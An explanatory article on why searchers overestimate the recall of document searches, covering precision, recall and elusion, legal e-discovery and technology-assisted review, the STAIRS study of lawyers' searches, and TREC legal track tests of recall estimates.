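# Why People Overestimate How Complete a Machine Search Is, and How an Overseer Can Check

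## Recall, precision and the documents nobody sees

A lawyer collecting evidence for a lawsuit, or a physician looking for every report of a drug's side effects, usually searches with software because there are too many documents to read. Information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, has two basic measures of how well a search worked. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant documents in the collection that the search returned.

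Anyone holding the results can check precision by reading them, but recall depends on documents that the search left out, which that person has normally never seen. People tend to overestimate recall. In the STAIRS study of the 1980s, an early test of full-text search, the lawyers believed they had found most of the evidence when they had found about a fifth of it.

Here, a document is relevant if the person who asked for the search would judge that it meets the request. Lawyers call such a document "responsive".

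### Four cells

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are relevant. A search returns 1,000 documents, 800 of them relevant. Every document then falls into one of four cells.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Left out (the null set) | 1,200 | 97,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The technical literature calls the cells true positives (TP, the 800), false positives (FP, the 200), false negatives (FN, the 1,200) and true negatives (TN, the 97,800). *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines recall as TP/(TP+FN), precision as TP/(TP+FP), and elusion, the share of the null set that is relevant, as FN/(FN+TN). Prevalence, which lawyers call "richness", is the share of the whole collection that is relevant.

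| Measure | Calculation | Value | Documents that someone must judge to know it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 800 / 1,000 | 80% | The returned documents |
| Recall | 800 / 2,000 | 40% | The returned documents and the null set |
| Elusion | 1,200 / 99,000 | 1.2% | The null set |
| Prevalence | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2% | The whole collection |

The user of this search sees only the top row of the first table. Four in five results are relevant, so the search seems to have worked. If the collection held only 850 relevant documents, the same 1,000 results, 800 of them relevant, would give a recall of 94%, and the user's screen would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to examine the bottom row, usually by reading a random sample of the null set.

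Such a sample gives an estimate of elusion, which is easy to misread. In the example, the search missed 1,200 relevant documents and found only 800, yet its elusion of 1.2% makes it sound nearly complete. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013), a survey of the field, warns that where relevant documents are rare, a search could find none of them and still have low elusion. In the example, a search that returned nothing would have an elusion of 2%. An excellent search can also have an elusion of 1.2%. Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 20,000 relevant ones, and a search returns 20,000 documents, of which 19,040 are relevant. The null set of 80,000 then holds 960 relevant documents, so elusion is 1.2%, but recall is 95%. To interpret an elusion figure, an overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether to rely on the search, therefore also needs the size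 of the null set and the number of relevant documents found.

Overall accuracy, the share of documents that the search classified correctly, is misleading for a similar reason. It is 98.6% in the first example, but a search that returned nothing would still score 98%.

Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. Returning the whole collection gives 100% recall and 2% precision, while returning only the document most likely to be relevant probably gives perfect precision and almost no recall. Researchers who want one number often use F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 53% here. F1 is useful for ranking systems, but an overseer who cares about missed documents still needs to see recall separately, because a system can raise its F1 by returning fewer irrelevant documents while missing just as many relevant ones.

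All these measures count every relevant document equally. Oard and Webber point out that low recall would be less worrying if the search had caught all the important documents, and that high recall could be inadequate if it had missed a crucial one. In the example, the percentage would be the same whether the 1,200 missed documents were all routine copies of meeting invitations or included the one e-mail that decides the case.

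### When a miss matters

Recall hardly matters for most everyday searches. Someone who wants a museum's opening hours needs one correct page and loses nothing if the search misses a thousand others that list the same hours. Web search engines developed to meet this kind of need, so their designers concentrate on making the first few results good.

Other tasks need the whole set. A systematic review in medicine gathers all the studies of a treatment to judge whether it works. Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, says in its standards that searches should be as extensive as possible, partly to reduce publication bias. This bias arises because studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that found nothing. A reviewer who collects only the studies that are easy to find may therefore reach a wrong answer with confidence, because the missing studies tend to have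 similar results. Cochrane also tells its authors to "maximize sensitivity whilst striving for reasonable precision", where sensitivity is the medical term for recall.

Safety work also requires finding every relevant document. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI search systems, gives the example of a physician who reviews the literature to identify drugs associated with a particular adverse reaction. One of its tasks is to find every paper in a medical collection that reports a given reaction, such as kidney injury. Similarly, if an auditor reports that a company's files contain no record of a certain failure, the value of that report depends entirely on the search's recall. Precision has no bearing on it, since there are no results to measure.

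Even where recall matters, few people demand every relevant document. A party to a lawsuit may agree, for example, to find at least 80% of the documents that meet a request (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021, *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*). The last few relevant documents can cost more to find than all the others together.

### How legal discovery works

Much of the evidence on recall comes from lawsuits, where one side has a strong reason to doubt the other's search. During discovery, a stage of a civil case, each party can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. In the United States, the 2006 amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure made clear that this duty covers all electronically stored information, including e-mail and spreadsheets, as well as paper.

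The requesting party begins with a request for production, which describes the documents it wants. The producing party assembles a collection from its own files, searches it for relevant documents, removes the privileged ones (mostly confidential communications with its lawyers) and hands over the rest. Oard and Webber stress how lopsided this arrangement is. The requesting party writes its request without access to the files, and its opponent then carries out the search. The requesting party receives documents from the top row of the table and ordinarily can't see the bottom row. The producing party has access to the bottom row and may prefer that certain documents stay there.

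A court can penalize the producing party for handing over too little or for burying the relevant documents under irrelevant ones. The law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, at a cost proportionate to what is at stake.

Some documents are left out before anyone searches, because the producing party decides whose files to collect, for which dates and of which types. Recall figures normally cover only what it collected. Oard and Webber mention an employee who received copies of relevant e-mails but whom nobody connected with the case. If the producing party never collects that employee's mailbox, those copies are missing from the 2,000 in the "relevant" column, and measuring the collection later will not reveal them.

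Filters that run one after another have a similar effect. If a keyword filter keeps 60% of the relevant documents, and a later search finds 80% of those that remain, recall over the original files is 48%. A report that gives only the 80% figure is accurate for the filtered collection, but it badly misleads readers about how many of the relevant documents in the original files were found.

### Keyword search

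Lawyers at first reviewed electronic documents the way they had reviewed paper ones, by reading all of them. Oard and Webber cite reviewers averaging 24.7 documents an hour in a 2006 exercise at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups test search methods on shared collections. At that speed, one person working full time would need about two years to review the 100,000 documents in the example.

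In a keyword search, the lawyers draw up a list of words and phrases, often combined with operators such as AND and OR. The software returns every document that matches, and people read only those. Yang and colleagues describe the keyword list as a yes-or-no classifier. A document that expresses the same idea in words that aren't on the list gets a "no", and nobody reads it.

The share of relevant documents lost this way varies widely. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) reported recall from 26% to 99% for eight keyword queries, four for TREC test topics and four from real legal matters. For a request about prepay transactions, a type of commodity deal, the query "pre-pay" OR "swap" found 44% of the relevant documents, and 96% of what it returned was irrelevant. Prevalence in these collections ranged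 from 0.25% to 3.92%, so the 2% in the worked example is realistic.

Queries with more terms did not reliably have higher recall. One query with 46 terms had the lowest recall, 26%, while a query with 9 terms reached 95%. The query with 99% recall had 98 terms and a precision of 1.9%, in a collection where 1.5% of all documents were relevant. Those figures imply that it returned about four-fifths of the collection.

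The TREC queries were quick attempts, and a patient searcher would have improved them. For the real matters, Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents that the original review had produced as relevant. That count leaves out any relevant documents the review missed, so the true recall of those four queries could be lower than reported.

### Technology-assisted review

Technology-assisted review, or TAR, replaces the keyword list with software that learns from examples. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), from an American legal research institute, defines it as using a computerized system to extend experts' judgments on a smaller set of documents to the rest of the collection. A published American court opinion first accepted the method in 2012. Systematic reviewers in medicine also use it.

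In the two-phase form, people first train the software and then let it sort the collection. Reviewers code an initial set of documents as relevant or not relevant. The software learns which features of the text go with relevance and scores every other document. The reviewers then code more documents, chosen either at random or from those whose relevance is least certain from the scores, and the software trains again. This repeats until further training is no longer worth the effort. The software then scores the collection a final time, and the lawyers choose a cutoff.

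Documents above the cutoff usually go to human reviewers, but the model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division provides for no human review of relevance at this stage. The documents below the cutoff are the null set, apart from any that reviewers already found during training.

The one-phase form has no separate training stage. Reviewers typically start by coding a batch of documents from a keyword search. The software trains on their decisions and ranks the remaining documents. The reviewers then code the top-ranked ones, and the software trains on those decisions too. This repeats until someone decides that enough relevant documents have turned up. The documents nobody has reviewed by then form the null set, so its size depends on the stopping rule, the stated condition under which the review may end.

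Cormack and Grossman simulated the loop 100 times for each of their eight tasks, in batches of 1,000 documents. Relevant documents came quickly at first. The yield fell noticeably at about 70% recall, and beyond 80% each new batch added very little. The researchers could measure recall because they already had relevance judgments. A team in a live review sees the yield fall without knowing what recall it has reached.

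Lawyers dispute whether one-phase or two-phase review is better. They often call two-phase review "TAR 1.0" and one-phase review "TAR 2.0", names that The Sedona Conference traces to marketing. On all eight tasks in the simulations, one-phase review took less human reading to reach 75% recall than two-phase review trained on randomly chosen documents. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the dispute because they hold trademarks on "continuous active learning", their name for the one-phase method.

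Yang and colleagues think one-phase and two-phase review are each useful, and that the choice depends on who does the reading. A senior lawyer who codes training documents might bill up to $1,000 an hour, and a contract lawyer who reads the rest about $40. When all reading costs the same, one-phase review is generally cheapest. In one of their examples, coding a document in the first phase cost ten times as much as reading one in the second. Stopping the training after 9 rounds and switching to the second phase then cost 41% less than a one-phase review of 20 rounds. Both reviews aimed for 80% recall, so the saving came from who read the documents rather than from finding fewer relevant ones.

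An AI research assistant is a language-model system that takes a request in ordinary words, runs its own searches of a collection or the web, reads some of the results and reports what it found. It can do this without a person labeling any documents as relevant or not. Its null set, the documents it did not identify as relevant, may include many that it never opened.

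## The STAIRS study: lawyers who believed they had found most of the evidence

Perceived recall is the share of the relevant documents that a searcher believes a search has found. The best-known evidence that it can be far too high comes from a lawsuit over the construction of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. One of the defendants had put its documents into STAIRS (STorage And Information Retrieval System), IBM's full-text search program. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well the company's lawyers could search it. The lawyers ended each search when they were satisfied that they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found only 20%.

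The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. In the 1970s typists had to enter text by hand, and Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, adds that they generally entered only the parts that editors considered most significant, a little over 100,000 pages in all. Searches may therefore have missed some documents because the search terms appeared only in passages that nobody had typed.

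In other ways the conditions favored the searchers. According to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), the two lawyers and two paralegals in the test had spent a year picking these documents out of a larger set, so they had already seen all of them. IBM thought well enough of the four to have them demonstrate STAIRS to prospective customers.

### How a search ended

The two lawyers, who led the defense, wrote 51 requests for information. A paralegal turned each request into keyword queries and searched until the results seemed to satisfy the request. The lawyer then rated paper copies of the documents as "vital", "satisfactory", "marginally relevant" or "irrelevant". Documents with any of the first three ratings counted as relevant. A lawyer who wanted more explained why in writing, and the paralegal searched again. Many requests went through ten or more revisions.

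The lawyers said that to defend the case they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request and all of the vital ones. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied with it. Blair and Maron took this statement to mean that the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

### Looking for the missed documents

To calculate recall, the researchers had to estimate how many relevant documents were left among the tens of thousands that no search had returned.

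A random sample of the whole collection would have been nearly useless for finding missed documents. Blair puts the usual total at 100 to 200 relevant documents per request, which is at most half a percent of the collection. If a search has missed 120 documents out of 40,000, a random sample of 300 will contain, on average, fewer than one of them. The researchers tried such sampling as a control and found no missed relevant documents.

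They therefore drew random samples from subsets likely to contain missed documents, such as documents that matched all but one of the terms in a successful query. The lawyers rated these samples believing they were ordinary search results. The researchers multiplied the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its subset to estimate how many the search had missed there. They used 11 of the 51 requests to check their sampling and look for bias in the ratings, which left 40 with a recall figure.

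Sampling error aside, each of these figures is an upper bound. Suppose a search found 30 relevant documents and, judging by the samples, missed 120. Estimated recall is 30/150, or 20%. If another 150 relevant documents lie in parts of the collection that nobody sampled, true recall is 30/300, or 10%. Blair and Maron warned that they might not have found even half of the missed documents, although the test had taken six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

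### The results

Mean recall over the 40 requests was 20%, and mean precision was 79%. Blair gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.9 percentage points for mean recall. The published results for each request show that the distribution of recall was lopsided.

| Recall | Requests |
|---|---|
| 2.8% to 9.6% | 8 |
| 10.4% to 19.4% | 21 |
| 20.3% to 24.7% | 4 |
| 41.0% to 50.0% | 6 |
| 78.7% | 1 |

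Half of the searches found less than 15% of the relevant documents, and only one search in 40 met the lawyers' standard. In nine searches, every returned document was relevant, so the lawyer could see nothing wrong in the results. Those nine searches found between 2.8% and 18.9% of the relevant documents.

The searches did better on "vital" documents, the ones that mattered most. The lawyers had asked for 100% recall of these, but it averaged 48.2%, plus or minus 14.8 percentage points. That average leaves out 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the samples found a vital document. If each of those requests had at least one in the collection, their recall was zero and the average falls to 32.6%.

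Who searched made little difference to recall. Average recall was 22.7% on one lawyer's requests and 18.0% on the other's. On five requests the lawyers also searched at the terminal themselves, averaging 15.2% recall against the paralegals' 10.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second comparison, with only five requests, could have detected only a very large one.

### Words that the searchers did not foresee

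A good query needs words that appear in most of the relevant documents but in few others. Blair and Maron thought this requirement was impossible to meet, and they found many examples of the problem among the missed documents.

For one request, about an accident, the queries used the word "accident" along with several relevant names. Many of the missed documents called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation", a "problem" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. One letter writer mentioned only "the subject of your last letter", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Critics of what had happened wrote "accident", while people who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, preferred terms like "unfortunate situation". The search therefore probably missed a disproportionate number of documents written by the people involved.

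Another request concerned "trap correction". The researchers found missed documents that called the same thing the "wire warp", and others that called it the "shunt correction system". They then learned that its inventor was Coxwell, whose own papers called it the "Roman circle method". Tests in another city had used the name "air truck". The researchers searched for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time.

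This happened with other requests too. For one, the lawyers' side had used 3 key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents. For another, the researchers added 44 terms to the original 4. The searches missed some documents because of misspellings such as "guage", and others because they listed girders and beams without using the phrase "steel quantity".

Blair reports that the company's list of synonyms, which seems an obvious remedy, did not lead to a single relevant document that ordinary searching had missed. An engineer had worked on the list full time for 18 months, at a cost of about $150,000. It linked engineering terms to one another, but the lawyers needed the different ways people had written about the legal issues.

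### What happens when terms are combined

Searches for some single words in this collection returned more than 10,000 documents. Searchers usually shorten such a list by adding a second term with AND, which limits the results to documents containing both. Each added term also removes the relevant documents that don't contain it.

Blair and Maron illustrated the loss with assumed probabilities. Say there is a 0.6 chance that the searcher thinks of the first term and a 0.7 chance that a relevant document contains it. For the second term the chances are 0.5 and 0.6. The probability that the searcher uses both terms and the document contains both is then

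0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126.

A five-term query has ten such probabilities to multiply. If all of them are 0.7, their product is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, so the query would find fewer than 3% of the relevant documents. If all of them are 0.5, it would find about one in a thousand. Queries with four or five combined terms were not uncommon in the test.

This arithmetic exaggerates the problem. It treats the ten events as independent, but documents about the same subject tend to share vocabulary, so a relevant document that contains one of the terms is more likely to contain the others. It also counts the chance that the searcher thinks of each term, which no longer matters once the query is written. If five terms each occur in 70% of the relevant documents, and occur independently, a query that requires all five has a recall of 0.7⁵, or 17%. Searchers also run many queries for one request and pool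 the results, which helps explain how the lawyers could reach 20% with queries like these. Still, adding a term with AND can never raise a query's recall and usually lowers it.

The problem gets worse as a collection grows, because longer lists of results push the searcher to add more terms. Sormunen (2000), in *A Method for Measuring Wide Range Performance of Boolean Queries*, found support for this in a laboratory test on Finnish news articles. The documents that limited high-recall searching only implied an important concept, much like the minutes that never named the accident. A query had to drop some of its terms to find them, and precision then fell steeply. In tests of AI search systems, recall has also fallen with collection size.

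### Why the lawyers were satisfied

Unforeseen wording and combined search terms account for the low recall, but they don't explain why the lawyers thought it was high. Blair and Maron pointed first to the high precision of the results, which were all that a user saw. A lawyer who saw that most of the retrieved documents were relevant might conclude that the search had missed few others.

They tested whether the lawyers were confusing precision with recall. If so, the searches the lawyers accepted at the first attempt should have had unusually high precision. Mean precision was 85.4% for those searches and 79.0% for all requests, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 1986, Blair added that the lawyers had asked for more searching on several requests where the first results already had a precision above 75%, in some cases as high as 100%. On other requests, precision dropped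 sharply as the search went on, but the lawyers still ended up satisfied. He concluded that their misjudgment was more complex than a confusion of the two measures.

The statistical comparison was a weak test because the 79.0% average includes the requests it was compared with. About 30% of requests needed substantial revision, and their precision was only 62.1%, 23 points below that of searches accepted at once. This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers calculated precision over everything returned for a request, and further searching often brings in more irrelevant documents. The extra searching may therefore have lowered precision, rather than low precision prompting the extra searching. The evidence counts against the idea that lawyers simply mistook precision for recall, but results with few irrelevant documents could still have made them more confident.

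Blair later favored an explanation from Don Swanson, an information retrieval researcher who had described a "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. Swanson was writing about scientists who believe they are keeping up with their field. So much can be found on any subject, he wrote, that it "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". On this account, people judge a search by how much they have found, not by what share of the total it is. At 20% recall, a lawyer with 100 to 200 relevant documents to find would have received 20 to 40 of them, enough reading that it may well feel like most of what exists. The STAIRS test is consistent with this explanation but did not test it. A test would compare requests with similar recall but very different numbers of relevant documents, to see whether the lawyers stopped searching sooner when there was more to read.

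The lawyers had read the whole collection, so it is also odd that they did not notice how much was missing. Blair and Maron's explanation was that people are much better at recognizing something than at recalling it unprompted. The lawyers were good at recognition. When they received the same documents again weeks or months later, they never changed one from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. According to Blair, they remembered the gist of documents they couldn't see, but not the exact wording or the number of documents. Sometimes a lawyer did remember more relevant documents than the search had returned, and the search continued, but it still ended with the lawyer satisfied. This explanation draws on general research about memory, as nobody tested the lawyers' memories directly.

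The lawyers also had no particular reason to distrust the software. They were not retrieval specialists, and IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%.

### Salton's objections

The most prominent critic was Gerard Salton, whose own early experiments had favored automatic text search. Blair and Maron had concluded from the STAIRS figures that full-text search works poorly in large collections and that having people index the documents by subject could be worth the cost. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) used the same figures but rejected these conclusions. He pointed out that Blair and Maron had not compared STAIRS with a manually indexed system, or a large collection with a small one.

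Salton thought the performance of STAIRS was typical of working systems, and even rather good. His main comparison was Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 manually indexed documents. Its high-precision searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Broader searches reached 89% recall at 20% precision, but the user had to look through 500 to 600 documents. That is hard work, but Salton did not consider it the unmanageable overload that Blair and Maron had described. In a NASA test on 44,000 titles and abstracts, about as many documents as in STAIRS, plain text searching had 78% recall and 63% precision. Salton concluded that the size of a collection mattered less than its subject matter and the type of query.

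Blair and Maron (1990) published a point-by-point response in *Full-text information retrieval*. In 1996, Blair made a broader argument that applies to any recall figure offered as reassurance. An evaluator who makes little effort to find the missed documents will find few of them and report high recall. "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations," Blair wrote. For the search that found 30 relevant documents and missed at least 120, an evaluator who gave up after finding 10 of the missed ones would report a recall of 30/40, or 75%. One who kept looking and found 120 would report 30/150, or 20%.

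Blair gave the example of a test on fewer than 1,000 *Harvard Business Review* articles, which people often cited against the STAIRS result. Its author, Carol Tenopir, ran four kinds of query on each topic and counted only the relevant documents that at least one of them had found. This left out any relevant documents that all four had missed, so the recall estimate was almost certainly too high. Blair had also questioned the recall estimates for Medlars, citing Swanson's criticism of how the evaluators had looked for missed documents.

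This argument is a good reason to distrust high recall figures, but it doesn't show how far off the Medlars or NASA figures were. It also leaves Salton's complaint about manual indexing unanswered, and Blair acknowledged that he and Maron had never measured how well manually indexed systems performed. That part of the dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a search. If Salton was right that 20% recall was normal for a good system, then the lawyers expected too much of good systems in general, and other users probably did too.

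### What a lawyer's satisfaction meant

The result comes from two lawyers and two paralegals working on one case with one program. The confidence interval reflects the variation among their 40 requests and doesn't measure how other lawyers would have done. The parties had just settled the lawsuit, so the lawyers may have stopped searching sooner than they would have with a trial ahead. Blair argued that most searchers would do worse, since few know their collections so well, and he cited a later study by Dabney that found similarly poor results in databases of case law. But few researchers have repeated the measurement in the same way. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) notes that the sampling method has not been widely used to build test collections.

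In the study, experienced lawyers who knew the documents and could revise a search as often as they liked accepted searches that had found a fifth of what they wanted. This shows that the error can happen, but one case cannot show how often it does.

The 75% figure was a threshold for being satisfied, and the lawyers did not write down a numerical estimate for each request. The usual summary, that they thought they had 75% and really had 20%, is therefore too precise about what they believed. A lawyer who signed might have believed that the search had found 76% of the documents or all of them. The data are also not enough to tell whether the lawyers were more confident about their better searches. Later studies addressed that question by asking searchers for a number.

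A signature could also have meant that the lawyer had enough documents. Blair recalls telling the lawyers to search until they had enough useful documents to conduct the defense, and says they proposed the 75% figure themselves. *FOMO* (2021), an analysis of legal search, suggests on these grounds that 20% recall may have met their needs. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) goes further and says the searches found all the relevant information, though not all the relevant documents. This is possible in principle, because ten memos may report the same fact and a lawyer may need only one.

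The lawyers' own statements count against this reading. They had called the full 75% essential to the defense, and Blair and Maron report that the lawyers were astonished by the results. The lawyers had also missed about half of the documents they themselves rated vital. Still, nobody checked whether the missed documents contained anything the lawyers didn't already know from the ones they had found.

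## How accurately searchers and software estimate their own recall

The STAIRS lawyers never gave a numerical estimate of their recall. Teams at TREC, the search-testing conference, did so in 2010 and 2011, mainly by using software to rank documents, and the organizers compared their estimates with measured values. In 2010, more of the estimates were too high than too low, and a few were nearly right.

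### Turning probabilities into a recall estimate

*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, describes the Learning task, which used 685,592 e-mails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. For each of eight requests for documents, called topics, the organizers supplied a seed set of 355 to 1,839 documents already coded as relevant or not relevant. Eight teams used these examples to rank the whole collection and estimate each document's probability of being relevant. They submitted 20 "runs", each containing almost 5.5 million probabilities.

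Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of recall. If 100 documents each have a 30% chance of being relevant, about 30 should be. Suppose a system's probabilities add up to 1,500 for the 20,000 top-ranked documents and to 1,000 for the other 665,592. The collection then holds an estimated 2,500 relevant documents, and someone who reads the top 20,000 should find about 1,500 of them, so estimated recall is 60%.

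This estimate depends heavily on the low-ranked documents, which nobody would think of reading. In the example, their average probability of being relevant is 0.0015. If the average were 0.01, the probabilities would add up to 6,656 relevant documents, and estimated recall would fall to 18%. If it were 0.0002, they would add up to only 133, and estimated recall would rise to 92%. The seed sets were a poor guide to such small probabilities because relevant documents were far more common in them than in the collection. For one topic, 71% of the seed documents were relevant, compared with about 0.9% of all documents.

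To measure actual recall, the organizers drew a sample of 2,720 documents for each topic. Three reviewers, mostly law students, judged each document, and the majority decided whether it was relevant. The sample included every document that any run had ranked in its top 100, but only about one in 1,100 of the roughly 600,000 documents that every run had ranked low. Each relevant document sampled from the low-ranked group therefore counted as about 1,100 relevant documents in the estimate.

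The "actual" figures are estimates too. For one topic, the organizers estimated that there were 2,544 relevant documents, with a 95% confidence interval from 479 to 4,608. Reviewers could also have inflated the totals by mistakenly marking a few low-ranked documents as relevant, which would make the teams' recall look lower than it was.

### The 2010 estimates

Cormack and colleagues compared actual and estimated recall at several cuts. A cut is the number of top-ranked documents a team would keep. At 20,000 documents, about 3% of the collection, the estimate was too high in 13 runs and too low in 7. The table shows six runs at this cut and at a much deeper one. All figures are averages over the eight topics.

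| Run | Actual recall, top 20,000 | Estimated | Actual recall, top 200,000 | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox (xrceLogA) | 49.8% | 51.7% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| Open Text (otL10bT) | 43.9% | 68.8% | 69.7% | 99.2% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb (BckExtA) | 42.5% | 8.0% | 76.1% | 49.7% |
| Democritus University (DUTHsdtA) | 29.9% | 86.5% | 79.6% | 90.1% |
| Democritus University (DUTHsdeA) | 29.9% | 43.0% | 79.6% | 82.5% |
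| Ursinus College (URSK35T) | 17.0% | 25.9% | 39.4% | 93.3% |

The two Democritus runs have the same actual recall on every topic and at every cut, so they almost certainly used the same ranking. A third run from the team had the same actual recall too, with an estimate of 69.5% for the top 20,000. One search produced estimates of 43%, 69.5% and 86.5%, depending on how the team converted its scores into probabilities. Errors by the human reviewers can't explain this spread, since at most one of the three estimates could be right, whatever the true recall was.

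The count of 13 to 7 overstates the evidence for a tendency to overestimate. Runs from one team usually share methods, and at the 20,000-document cut each team's runs all erred in the same direction. Five teams estimated too high and three too low. Across all runs, the average estimate was 34%, barely above the average actual recall of 32%. The tendency was clearer at the 200,000-document cut, where 14 of the 20 estimates were too high and the average estimate was 76%, compared with an average actual recall of 67%.

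Estimates that suggested a nearly complete search were particularly unreliable. At the 200,000 cut, seven runs from three teams had an estimated recall above 90% but an actual recall between 39% and 80%. Selecting the highest estimates is bound to include many overestimates, but an overseer who accepts searches because of their high reported recall makes the same selection. Inflated totals may explain some of the shortfall, but they could hardly explain the gap of more than 50 points in the Ursinus run.

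Some estimates were well calibrated, meaning that they matched the measured results. For one Xerox run that isn't in the table, estimated recall was within 2.2 percentage points of measured recall at all four cuts that the organizers reported. This was the best-calibrated search, but it had lower recall than the other two Xerox runs. The figures are also averages across topics, so overestimates on some topics could have offset underestimates on others. At the 20,000 cut, the run's actual recall ranged from 15% on one topic to 64% on another. An overseer usually has a single search to judge, so errors can't offset each other in this way.

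An estimate can also match actual recall at one cutoff by luck. A run from RMIT University and the University of Melbourne had an estimated recall of 28.0% for the top 50,000 documents and an actual recall of 27.8%. The estimate was too low for the top 20,000 (13.8% against 20.9%) and too high for the top 200,000 (67.1% against 52.8%). It was rising faster than actual recall and happened to cross it near 50,000. A check at only one depth would not have revealed this.

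Underestimating recall is also a problem, because it can lead a team to return too many documents. Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb's rankings were among the better ones, but their probabilities implied far too many relevant documents in the rest of the collection. The organizers calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, at the cutoff implied by each team's probabilities. One of the team's runs averaged 7.7%, when the best cutoffs for the same rankings would have given 37.5%. On the topic with about 2,544 relevant documents, its F1 was 1.0%, roughly the score from returning several hundred thousand documents. A client would notice the bill for reading that many documents, but would have no such warning if a team overestimated its recall and stopped early.

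Cormack and colleagues concluded that the systems were "particularly poor" at helping users decide when to stop, and named Xerox as one of the few exceptions.

### The 2011 estimates

The task was repeated in 2011 on the same collection with three topics, and teams could now get better information. A team could ask the Topic Authority, the lawyer who defined what counted as relevant, for up to 1,000 relevance decisions per topic, according to the *Proceedings* (2011) from NIST, the US standards institute that hosts TREC.

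NIST's *Legal Track results* compare the number of relevant documents implied by each run's probabilities with the number the organizers measured. This checks recall indirectly, because a searcher who underestimates the total will overestimate the share of it that a given set of results contains. The table covers five runs by two companies, Recommind and OpenText.

| | Topic 401 | Topic 402 | Topic 403 |
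|---|---|---|---|
| Measured total | 20,017 | 3,012 | 1,239 |
| Recommind (03T) | 15,540 | 2,955 | 8,112 |
| Recommind (04T) | 20,653 | 5,488 | 16,573 |
| OpenText (FT2) | 4,452 | 1,231 | 1,336 |
| OpenText (HT1) | 11,759 | 6,252 | 7,811 |
| OpenText (BT1) | 5,731 | 1,194 | 9,030 |

Seven of these 15 estimates were too low and eight were too high. They ranged from less than a quarter of the measured total to more than 13 times that total. If a searcher on topic 401 had found 4,000 relevant documents and trusted the estimate of 4,452, they would have reported 90% recall. Their recall based on the measured total would have been 20%, the same as in STAIRS. On topic 403 all five estimates were too high, so a searcher who relied on them would have thought the search less complete than it was.

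The errors seem to depend on how common the relevant documents were. Four of the five estimates were too low for the topic with the most relevant documents, and all five were too high for the topic with the fewest. This would happen if the systems gave too little weight to differences between topics, but three topics are too few to establish it.

More work did not reliably produce better estimates. The first Recommind run took 655 person-hours, including 500 spent reviewing documents. Its estimate was within 2% of the measured total on topic 402 but more than six times too high on topic 403. The second run, for which NIST lists 230 hours, had an estimate within 4% on topic 401 but 13 times too high on topic 403. NIST records no review for OpenText's FT2 run, whose estimate was within 8% on topic 403 but off by a factor of 4.5 on topic 401. OpenText's other two runs, HT1 and BT1, took 14 hours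 each. On topic 402, NIST lists an estimate of twice the measured total for HT1 and well under half of it for BT1.

e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a practitioner's commentary, quotes the track coordinators' finding that several teams had reached recall about as high as current methods could measure. The same passage calls for more accurate tools for estimating recall during a review, so that lawyers could reasonably decide that "enough is enough".

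### "Call your shot"

TREC later tested a decision closer to the one the STAIRS lawyers had made. In the Total Recall track of 2015 and 2016, a team submitted documents one at a time, and a server immediately revealed whether each was relevant. A team "called its shot" by telling the server during the search that it believed it had reached a certain point.

The 2015 track had three such points: 70% recall, 80% recall and a "reasonable" result. Taken literally, a team's call at either of the first two is an estimate of its own recall, which the organizers can check. But Cormack and Grossman, who helped run the track and also entered it, report in NIST's *Proceedings* (2015) that they did not try to quantify the recall of their own runs. They used the three points as increasing levels of completeness that a reader might interpret as "good", "better" and "best", so their "70%" calls can't show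 whether they overestimated their recall.

The call became compulsory in 2016, but only for a "reasonable" result. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest's *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* defines this as the point where further effort would be disproportionate. The main test had 34 topics and about 290,000 e-mails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Average recall at the call varied greatly.

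| Who made the call | Average recall at the call |
|---|---|
| San Francisco State University (SFSU), two automatic runs | 97% |
| The organizers' automatic baseline, two runs | 95% |
| University of Waterloo (UW), four automatic runs | 92% to 95% |
| e-Discovery Team, people using search software | 74% |
| Catalyst (catres), people using search software | 74% |
| IMS, four automatic runs | 23% to 78% |

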